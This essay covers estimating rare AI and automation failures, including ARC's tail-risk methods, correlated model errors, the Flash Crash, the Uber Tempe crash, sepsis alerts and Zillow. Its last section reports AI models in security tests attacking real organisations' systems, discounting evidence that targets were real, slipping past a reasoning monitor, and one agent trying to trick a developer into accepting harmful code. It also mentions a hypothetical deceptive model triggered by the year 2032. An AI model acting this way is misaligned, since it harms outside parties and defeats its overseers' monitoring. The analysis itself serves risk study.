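Some failures may be too rare for anyone to find an example. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, proposes estimating their probability from a network's internal structure. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe can be calculated as (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without finding an input that activates all 20.

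In some cases, this approach must work better than a search. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 ones and zeros. Finding an input that produces one particular string is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate that a random input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it.

The assumption of independence can also give absurd results. A network might calculate the same complicated yes-or-no answer twice and check whether the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that processes the network layer by layer may discard the information that the answers have the same source, treat them as separate coin tosses, and put the chance of a match at 50%.

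In its first experiments, ARC estimated how often very small language models would choose a particular next word when given random text. The true probabilities, which the researchers measured with about 4 billion samples, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use about as much computing as 65,000 runs of the model. One method recorded the model's internal states, split each into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, so 1,000 recorded states would yield a million artificial ones. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

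That ranking depended on how the researchers scored the methods. They had adjusted every method's estimates with constants fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. ARC's recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

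Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 1 in 10 internal states passes a first threshold on the way to the rare output, 1 in 10 of those passes a second, and so on, an event with a probability of 1 in a million takes six steps. The method's estimates centred more closely on the truth than ARC's but were more scattered, and some were far too low. It generally scored better when over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, while ARC's method scored better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. A developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer ARC's method, which tends to overestimate.

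*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, May 2026) estimates a network's behaviour without running it. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, variances, correlations and higher-order quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. With about as much computing as 5,695 samples, it had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of roughly 1 in 570,000. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

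These were simple, untrained networks with random weights, and the inputs were random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Training creates the structure that makes a network useful, but also structure that the method does not track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the result as part of the base case for a much harder problem, and ARC says trained networks remain challenging even when they are tiny. The bank could not yet use the method on its lending model, and the bank also has no formula for the distribution of its applicants.

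### What a change of context leaves standing

The methods differ in what people must specify beforehand and in how much of an estimate remains useful when conditions change.

| Method | What someone must specify | What remains useful after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | What counts as a failure, which can be as broad as "a loan that loses money" | Nothing, unless the change is irrelevant to the failures |
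| Good–Turing | How to sort situations into kinds | Nothing, if the change alters how often each kind occurs |
| Extreme-value forecasts | The behaviour and a way to measure it | The probabilities for queries already tested, but not the forecast for new ones |
| Importance sampling and model mixtures | The behaviour and a judge that recognises it | The probabilities for the same queries, if the same answers are still harmful |
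| ARC's estimates | A detector for the catastrophe and a formula for the inputs | The method itself, which can run again with a new formula |

Probabilities for individual queries are useful when only the mix of queries changes, as the mix of applicants did when the bank opened its website. If a recession brings a chatbot many more questions about debt, its developer can calculate the new overall failure rate without another test, provided someone has measured the rate for debt questions separately.

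That calculation fails if the same answers become more dangerous. Advice to borrow for a new kitchen could ruin a restaurant owner once the government has closed restaurants. The model is as likely as before to give this advice, so every method that used the old judge would return the same low estimate of harm.

Broad definitions of failure help with this problem. If a bank counts loans that lose money, instead of listing the errors its model might make, its count will include losses from causes that nobody imagined. The rule of three has this advantage over the more sophisticated methods, but the bank has to wait for the losses to occur. The more sophisticated methods can give a warning before the first failure because someone has already specified what to look for.

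ARC's approach might eventually let developers test a system against conditions that have never occurred, since they could replace the formula for the inputs with one that covers a wider range. ARC suggests adding random noise to the training inputs or using a red team's output. For the bank, noisy loan forms would have the same limitation as a simulator that generates only forms.

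## Why one change of context can do so much harm

Even if a bank knew exactly how often its model would fail, it still wouldn't know how much it could lose. Ordinary mistakes tend to be small and unconnected, but when the context changes, each mistake can cost more and thousands can happen together. Other systems may also react in ways that add to the damage, sometimes within minutes.

### Losses that grow faster than errors

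Take a year in which the bank makes 10,000 car loans. As before, it earns $1,000 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $4,000 on each default, or $9,000 after a collapse in used-car prices. Its profit for the year would be:

| | Ordinary car prices | Collapsed car prices |
|---|---|---|
| **5% of borrowers default** | $7.5 million | $5.0 million |
| **15% of borrowers default** | $2.5 million | −$5.0 million |

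The recession alone costs the bank $5 million and the fall in car prices alone costs $2.5 million, but together they cost $12.5 million. The extra $5 million comes from the 1,000 defaults that the recession adds, each of which the fall in prices makes $5,000 more expensive. If the model still predicts a 5% default rate when the true rate is 15%, its error is the same whether or not car prices fall, but the resulting loss is twice as large if they do.

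The two changes are also likely to happen together. In a recession, lenders repossess more cars, and selling them all pushes prices down. If the bank has $4 million in reserve, it survives the first three outcomes in the table and fails in the fourth. Its failure does further harm because it stops lending to everyone, including the customers whose risk its model had judged correctly.

### Errors that do not cancel out

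With n loans that each default with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

where ρ is the correlation between any two loans. If the 10,000 loans are independent and 5% default on average, the standard deviation is about 22 defaults. Bad luck with some borrowers mostly cancels good luck with others. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 219.

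Size gives a bank little protection if its loans are correlated. With a million independent loans, the standard deviation of the default rate would fall from 0.22 percentage points to 0.02. With a correlation of 0.01, it would stay at about 2.2 points however many loans the bank made, because a recession affects the new borrowers too.

Safeguards have the same weakness. Suppose harm occurs only if three safeguards fail together, and each fails with probability p = 1 in 10,000. If one shared cause can also disable all three, with probability c, the chance of harm is roughly

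p³ + c

If three safeguards each fail with probability 1 in 10,000 and their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 1 in a trillion. A shared cause that disables all three with probability 1 in a million raises this to about 1 in a million, a million times higher. Making each safeguard ten times more reliable would cut the probability of three independent failures to 1 in a quadrillion but leave the total almost unchanged. Over 10 million transactions, engineers who assumed independence would expect practically no joint failures, but about ten would occur.

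The shared cause is also easy to overlook, since it accounts for only 1 in 100 of each safeguard's failures. An engineer who investigated 50 failures of one safeguard would have a 60% chance of finding only separate causes. This is why a good maintenance record can hide common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes many systems fail at once.

A failure probability of 1 in a million may be an average over different contexts. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) points out that rare failures can become much more likely under distribution shift, and gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Each copy might look safe in any test before then, and all the copies would reach 2032 at the same time.

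### Copies and near-copies of one model

A loan officer who misjudges restaurants affects one branch, while a model with the same fault affects every branch and every other bank that buys the model. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this situation mathematically, calling it algorithmic monoculture by analogy with farms that plant a single crop.

In one model, two employers choose from the same applicants. An algorithm ranks the applicants more accurately than either employer could alone, so each has a reason to use it. But if both use it, they can hire worse people on average than if each had relied on its own judgement, because the employer who picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, that employer would usually have got its first choice. This loss occurs even without a shock that exposes a shared fault.

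However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis that found monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more employers to choose from.

Buying models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 language models on Helm, a set of tests run at Stanford, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

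Models had more errors in common when they came from the same developer or shared a basic design. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs were different. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some answer keys are mistaken. Human experts who answered the same questions would probably share some errors too. Two strong models may also fail together less often than two weak ones, because they make fewer errors. The results still undermine any calculation that assumes models from different companies fail independently.

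The number of questions that every model gets wrong is another sign that their errors are not independent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), a study of 37 models, found 160 such questions in a set of more than 12,000. If the errors had been independent, even models that were wrong 80% of the time would all have missed only about three. Part of the difference arises because some questions are hard for every model. But the models also often converged on one wrong answer to these 160 questions, and sometimes all 37 chose it.

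Shared errors weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a language model as a judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own developer by an especially large margin. A bank that used a second model to review its loans could therefore mistake a high rate of agreement between the models for accuracy.

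The researchers also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not an error rate. The result still shows that having 20 employers to choose from gives little protection to someone whom the models misjudge in the same way.

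### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco and affected many Waymo cars at once. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the requests for confirmation came in a burst and created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers, which added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

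Suppose remote workers usually receive 10 requests a minute from cars and can answer 20. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 60, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait an hour. This happens even though the workers are as fast as before and each car's request is sensible on its own.

Asking for help is a good safeguard when cars get confused one at a time, but the power cut made many cars need help at once, which used up the help available. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. After this one, it began giving all its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

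The harm was mainly traffic jams, so the power cut was not a black swan by Taleb's definition. It would have been far more serious if the waiting cars had blocked ambulances on their way to a disaster.

### Programs that react to one another

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission carried out the official investigation. Their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) traces the crash to a large sale in an already nervous market. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

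The program had a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule makes sense only if heavy trading means there are plenty of willing buyers. But volume also rises when traders buy contracts and quickly sell them on. If that raised the volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program's target would double from 9,000 to 18,000, even if nobody wanted to keep the contracts. The program's own sales could set off this kind of trading, which would then raise its target further.

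The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

The damage had already spread to individual shares and funds. Falling prices triggered automatic orders to sell, and there were few buyers left. Over 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels. By 3:08 p.m., most prices had returned to normal.

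*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) uses records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before to study firms that buy and sell within the day without building up large holdings. The combined net holdings of these firms never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 for long. The fastest of them, the high-frequency traders, responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the previous days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour.

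The crash therefore didn't require the fast traders' programs to malfunction. Their ordinary behaviour had different consequences once a huge seller arrived and other buyers withdrew.

The 2010 Flash Crash is indirect evidence about learned systems, because the selling program followed a rule written by people, and most of the other programs involved probably did too. But the feedback depends on how each program responds to changes in price or volume, not on where its rule came from. A learned program might handle a repeat of the crash better if its training data included the first one, but that data would be less useful if the other traders had since replaced their programs.

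AI agents that repair computer systems could create a similar loop. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, an essay on software failures, Hochstein (2026) predicts that agents will fix many routine faults but will eventually make a fault worse. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the effects of the failed repairs, possibly while the agents kept trying to fix it. This is a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible because each repair changes the system that the next one has to work on.

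### Faster than anyone can step in

The total damage depends on how many harmful actions a system takes before someone stops it:

damage = actions per day × average loss per action × days until the halt

In the worst case above, the bank loses an average of $500 on each new loan. If it makes 40 loans every working day and notices the problem after 60 working days, once missed payments have accumulated, it has lost $1.2 million. An online lender that makes 4,000 such loans a day loses the same amount by the afternoon of the first day.

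Automation usually increases the first number in this formula without shortening the delay. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after it installed faulty software. Its program was not a learned one either. Staff stopped it quickly by the standards of almost any human organisation, but the firm had already lost too much to remain independent.

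An automatic halt can act as quickly as an automatic trader. In the Flash Crash, a computer paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough for prices to steady. Reversibility also matters, because exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, but a road crash can't be undone.

### How much the worst cases cost

These mechanisms tend to produce many small losses and a few enormous ones. The standard mathematical description of such losses is the Pareto distribution, a power law with a minimum. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

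P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

for any x above m. Lower values of α mean a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the losses above any level t average αt/(α − 1). With α = 2, for example, losses above $1,000 average $2,000, and losses above $1 million average $2 million.

From this, one can work out how much of the total the worst cases account for. Let q be the fraction of cases that count as the worst, such as 0.01 for the costliest 1%. The formula for the chance of a loss puts their lower limit at t = m × q^(−1/α). Their average is then q^(−1/α) times the overall average, so their share of the total is

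q × q^(−1/α) = q^(1 − 1/α)

In December 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published cost estimates from its own use of coding agents. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, by Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, reports that the costliest 10% of 25,400 sessions accounted for 57% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes, and the costliest 1% for 20%. The table compares these shares with those from some simple distributions. Large losses become rare much faster in an exponential distribution than in a Pareto distribution.

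| | Share of the costliest 10% | Share of the costliest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution | 33% | 6% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 32% | 10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.32 | 57% | 32% |
| Apollo's sessions | 57% | 20% |

A Pareto distribution with α = 1.32 matches the 57% share of cost from the costliest tenth of sessions. Under this distribution, the costliest tenth of that group would also account for 57% of the group's cost, so the costliest 1% of all sessions would account for 0.57 × 0.57, or 32%, of the total. The actual figure was 20%, so the most expensive sessions were less extreme than the distribution predicts.

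One explanation is that losses have a cutoff, a level beyond which they become rare much faster than the power law predicts. Losses from coding mistakes might have a cutoff because an agent can destroy only the files it can reach. But the two shares, 57% and 20%, are not enough to establish one. They would have been the same without a cutoff if only 34% of the sessions had caused any loss and those losses had followed a Pareto distribution with α = 1.83.

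Scheurer and colleagues fitted several distributions to their cost data. Pareto distributions with and without a cutoff fit best, and an exponential fit much worse. The cutoff matters little for the sessions already recorded but a great deal for a larger deployment. In 254 million sessions, 10,000 times as many as were recorded, the most expensive session would typically cost about $10,000 with the cutoff and about $760,000 without it.

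The costliest 1% of Apollo's sessions numbered only 254, and all the figures are estimates for one organisation's coding work. Any cutoff may also depend on the context. If someone gives the same agent access to a bank's payment system, a mistake can do far more damage than deleting a file, and records from the old setting do not show where the new cutoff lies.

Public reports give a rougher picture of how severe agents' mistakes are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described online. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe (critical or irreversible harm). If a significant incident did ten times as much harm as a minor one, and a severe incident ten times as much as a significant one, the severe 3.4% would account for about 62% of the total harm. The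 factor of ten is an assumption, nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to write about a disaster than a nuisance.

Heavy tails also make a falling failure rate less reassuring. Scheurer and colleagues warn that training and testing mostly target common failures that do little harm, so total harm can grow while misbehaviour becomes rarer. For example, 10,000 small mistakes at $20 each and two severe ones at $500,000 each would cost $1.2 million. Eliminating 90% of the small mistakes would cut the number of failures by almost 90% but the total cost by only 15%. If the number of severe mistakes then rose from two to three, the total cost would rise to $1.52 million.

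### Whether real losses are bounded

When α is 1 or less, the average of a Pareto distribution is infinite. Critics reply that no real loss is infinite. An insurer cannot pay out more than the sum of its policy limits, and a bank cannot lose more on its loans than it has lent. The power law must therefore stop holding above some size of loss, even if it fits every loss seen so far.

This objection is correct about infinite averages. Suppose the bank's lending incidents follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and a minimum loss of $10,000, but the bank can never lose more than its whole loan book of $500 million. With a cap H, the average loss per incident is

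m[1 + ln(H/m)]

or about $118,000. Raising the cap tenfold would add only $23,000 to this average.

But even with the cap, the bank's past losses are not a good guide to its expected losses. Incidents that cost more than $1 million make up 1% of all incidents and 61% of the expected cost. The bank has a 37% chance of having 100 incidents without one that large. Its average recorded loss would then be about $47,000, well under half the true average.

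A bound on losses is also useless if it is larger than the loss that would cause ruin. If the bank has $40 million of capital, each incident has a 1 in 4,000 chance of wiping it out. With 100 incidents a year, the annual chance of ruin is 2.5%, and it would be the same if the loan book were worth $5 billion. A limit of $2 million per incident would prevent any single incident from ruining the bank, but a shared cause that produced 30 incidents of that size at once could still cost it $60 million.

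## Whether known failures were foreseeable

If most so-called black swans were foreseeable, investigations of past failures should show that somebody had the necessary information beforehand. Four well-documented cases provide a test: a death caused by a self-driving test car, a surge of alerts in hospitals, a property company's losses, and break-ins by AI models during security tests. For each, it helps to ask what changed, who had foreseen it, what check would have shown it, and how the harm grew.

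### A pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

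| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
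| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The software tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross in front of the car, because it discarded its record of where she had been each time its label for her changed. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only if it consistently recognised the person as a pedestrian, and it never did. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour. The unstable labels were a failure of perception, but the system's designers had decided to discard the record and make no allowance for jaywalkers.

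Little had changed in the cars' environment. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their human operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained the operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved into the road. In Rumsfeld's terms, jaywalking was an unknown known, because staff had prepared for it but the software's design left it out. Testing the software with the same dummies would probably have exposed the gap.

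The mistake became fatal because Uber had weakened several safeguards. When the software detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited one second before acting, because engineers worried about false alarms. It didn't warn the operator during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

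These decisions all relied on the operator to step in. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator in Tempe looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross and Arizona's weak oversight.

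The Uber operator's inattention was foreseeable too. Research had long shown that people are bad at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Its cars had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

Uber later simulated the crash with updated software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows that a fix was possible, but the engineers who wrote it knew which accident it had to prevent.

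### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have installed, gives each patient a risk score and can alert staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the number of alerts before and after hospitals had their first COVID-19 cases in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Three weeks before those cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and the model generated 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

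Two changes contributed. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. If the hospitals had lost only patients who would never have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 came from sicker patients, the new disease, or both.

These extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and more than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died. But many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral. An alert could therefore correctly identify a patient in danger and still prompt the wrong treatment, so part of what had changed was how staff should respond to a correct alert.

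Public-health planners had expected a pandemic for decades, but Wong and colleagues mention nobody who had asked what one would do to a sepsis model. A simple count of daily alerts would have shown the problem early, even if nobody had imagined a pandemic. In the eight weeks before the first cases, the average number of alerts stayed between 863 and 983 a day. It reached 1,042 two weeks after the first cases and 1,504 five weeks after them.

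The alerts multiplied when nurses had the least time for them, much as the San Francisco power cut produced more requests than Waymo's staff could answer. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, observed in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The pause ended the interruptions but also stopped any useful alerts, and nobody measured its effect on patients.

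The model ranked patients poorly even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 27,697 patients, found an AUROC of 0.63, much worse than the developer had reported and not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The data ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to McKnight's Senior Living, so any hospital that had tested the model on its own patients could have discovered this weakness before COVID-19 arrived. The organisations also failed by adopting the model so widely without such tests and by having no plan for a flood of alerts.

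### Zillow's houses

Zillow, a US property website, also ran a business that bought homes, renovated them and resold them a few months later. It used an algorithm to help set its offers, which required predicting each home's resale price. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced that it was closing the business. It had reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

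US house prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to summer 2021, and then the growth slowed. Zillow could lose money even without a fall in prices if it paid for growth that did not happen, and it admitted that it had bought homes for more than it then expected to sell them for.

A company can lose money using a pricing model even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose every home is worth $400,000, and the model's offers are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or too low. Owners who know their homes well accept the high offers and reject the low ones, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. A test on randomly chosen homes would not reveal this, because the average error there is zero. It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss arose this way, but a company in this business should judge its model by its errors on the homes it buys.

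Zillow had warned investors in its annual report that its prices could be wrong, so the danger was a known unknown. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors that Zillow could have blamed black swan events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no more such events. This is close to Taleb's advice, although Barton reached that conclusion after the loss.

The losses grew because Zillow bought homes much faster than it sold them. It bought about 3,800 in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when it sold 3,032. It committed most of its money before it could check its forecasts against resale prices. A cap on unsold homes would have limited the damage whatever the cause of the error. Opendoor, a competitor, bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter and reported a net loss of $57 million, so the slowdown alone does not explain Zillow's result.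 The model was responsible for the overestimates, but the company chose to more than double its purchases before it knew how accurate the forecasts were.

### Security tests on the real internet

AI developers test whether their models could help with cyberattacks by asking them to break into practice networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

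The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left a connection open. The six runs made up three incidents because the models attacked the same organisation in four of them.

That review had missed a set of records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many unrelated to security. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

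The same attack that is a correct answer in a practice network does real harm on the internet. There were signs that the models were on the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised that the internet was real and stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the record.

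The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The date was correct but presumably looked wrong because the model's training data came from earlier years.

Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The information was therefore available, but the model discounted it while pursuing its task. Anthropic called this biased reasoning,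 and described the model's willingness to risk harm for the task as recklessness.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models, but it had never run a security test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. When it later built replicas with these features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The replicas were simulations, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

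A much simpler check would have prevented the incidents, but neither Anthropic nor its partner had verified that the test machines were cut off from the internet. Nobody monitored the runs live, though each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Even a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model failed because it concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

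### Six runs in 141,006, or nine in 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was among 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick a software developer into accepting harmful code. The developer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

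Anthropic's first review gives a rate of about 1 run in 23,500, while the British test gives about 1 in 5 for Mythos 5. At the lower rate, about one in every 550 tests of 43 runs would include an affected run.

The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's total covers many models and tasks, including runs in which a model could have reached the internet but may not have done so. AISI gave a few models one difficult challenge, deliberately allowed internet access, and counted a wider range of actions. In some of its runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its limits. AISI's runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The contrast shows only that a failure rate from one setting may not hold in another.

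AISI had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it for earlier models, but it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It expected agents to use the connection to download tools and did not anticipate that they would target people. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

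### Neglected precautions or flawed models

Many security professionals regard these incidents as failures to take ordinary precautions. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, that the principles of the past three decades still decide the outcome. On this view, a test environment should make it impossible for a model to attack a real system, so why the model tries to matters little. In July, Anthropic similarly described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models.

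By September, Anthropic still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now thought that the models had behaved badly and that its first report had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. British researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

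Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept part of each account. They regard the incidents as mainly a security problem and expect more benefit from better controls than from further work on the models' behaviour. But they do not think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

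The evidence supports both readings, to different degrees in different runs. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation, so clearer instructions might have been enough. Mythos 5 carried on despite strong signs that its situation was real, which is hard to blame on a faulty connection. A faulty connection explains the British case even less well, because the internet access was intentional, although nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

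The choice of interpretation also affects who should have foreseen the problem. Checking a network connection is routine and needs no theory of how an AI model reasons, but predicting that a model would treat the correct date as evidence of a simulation is much harder. This makes precautions that hold whatever the model does valuable, and AISI (2026) now requires them for its tests.

### Foreseen, foreseeable or neither

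In the table below, "foreseen" means that someone involved had considered that kind of event beforehand. "Foreseeable" means that nobody is known to have considered it, or to have taken it seriously enough, but a reasonable check at the time would probably have revealed it.

| Case | Class | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Uber:** a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | Foreseen | Uber trained its operators for it |
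| **Uber:** the operator stops watching the road | Foreseen | Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones |
| **Hospitals:** a pandemic multiplies sepsis alerts | Foreseeable | A running count would have shown the rise within about two weeks |
| **Zillow:** forecasts are too high while purchases grow | Foreseen | Zillow had warned investors about pricing errors, though not on this scale |
| **Anthropic:** test machines can reach the internet | Foreseeable | A check of the connections would have shown it |
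| **Anthropic:** models discount signs that systems are real | Neither | Milder forms were known, but nobody expected this severity or had tested for it in these conditions |
| **AISI:** agents use permitted internet access against people | Foreseeable | AISI knew that access carried a risk but had not reassessed it for newer models |

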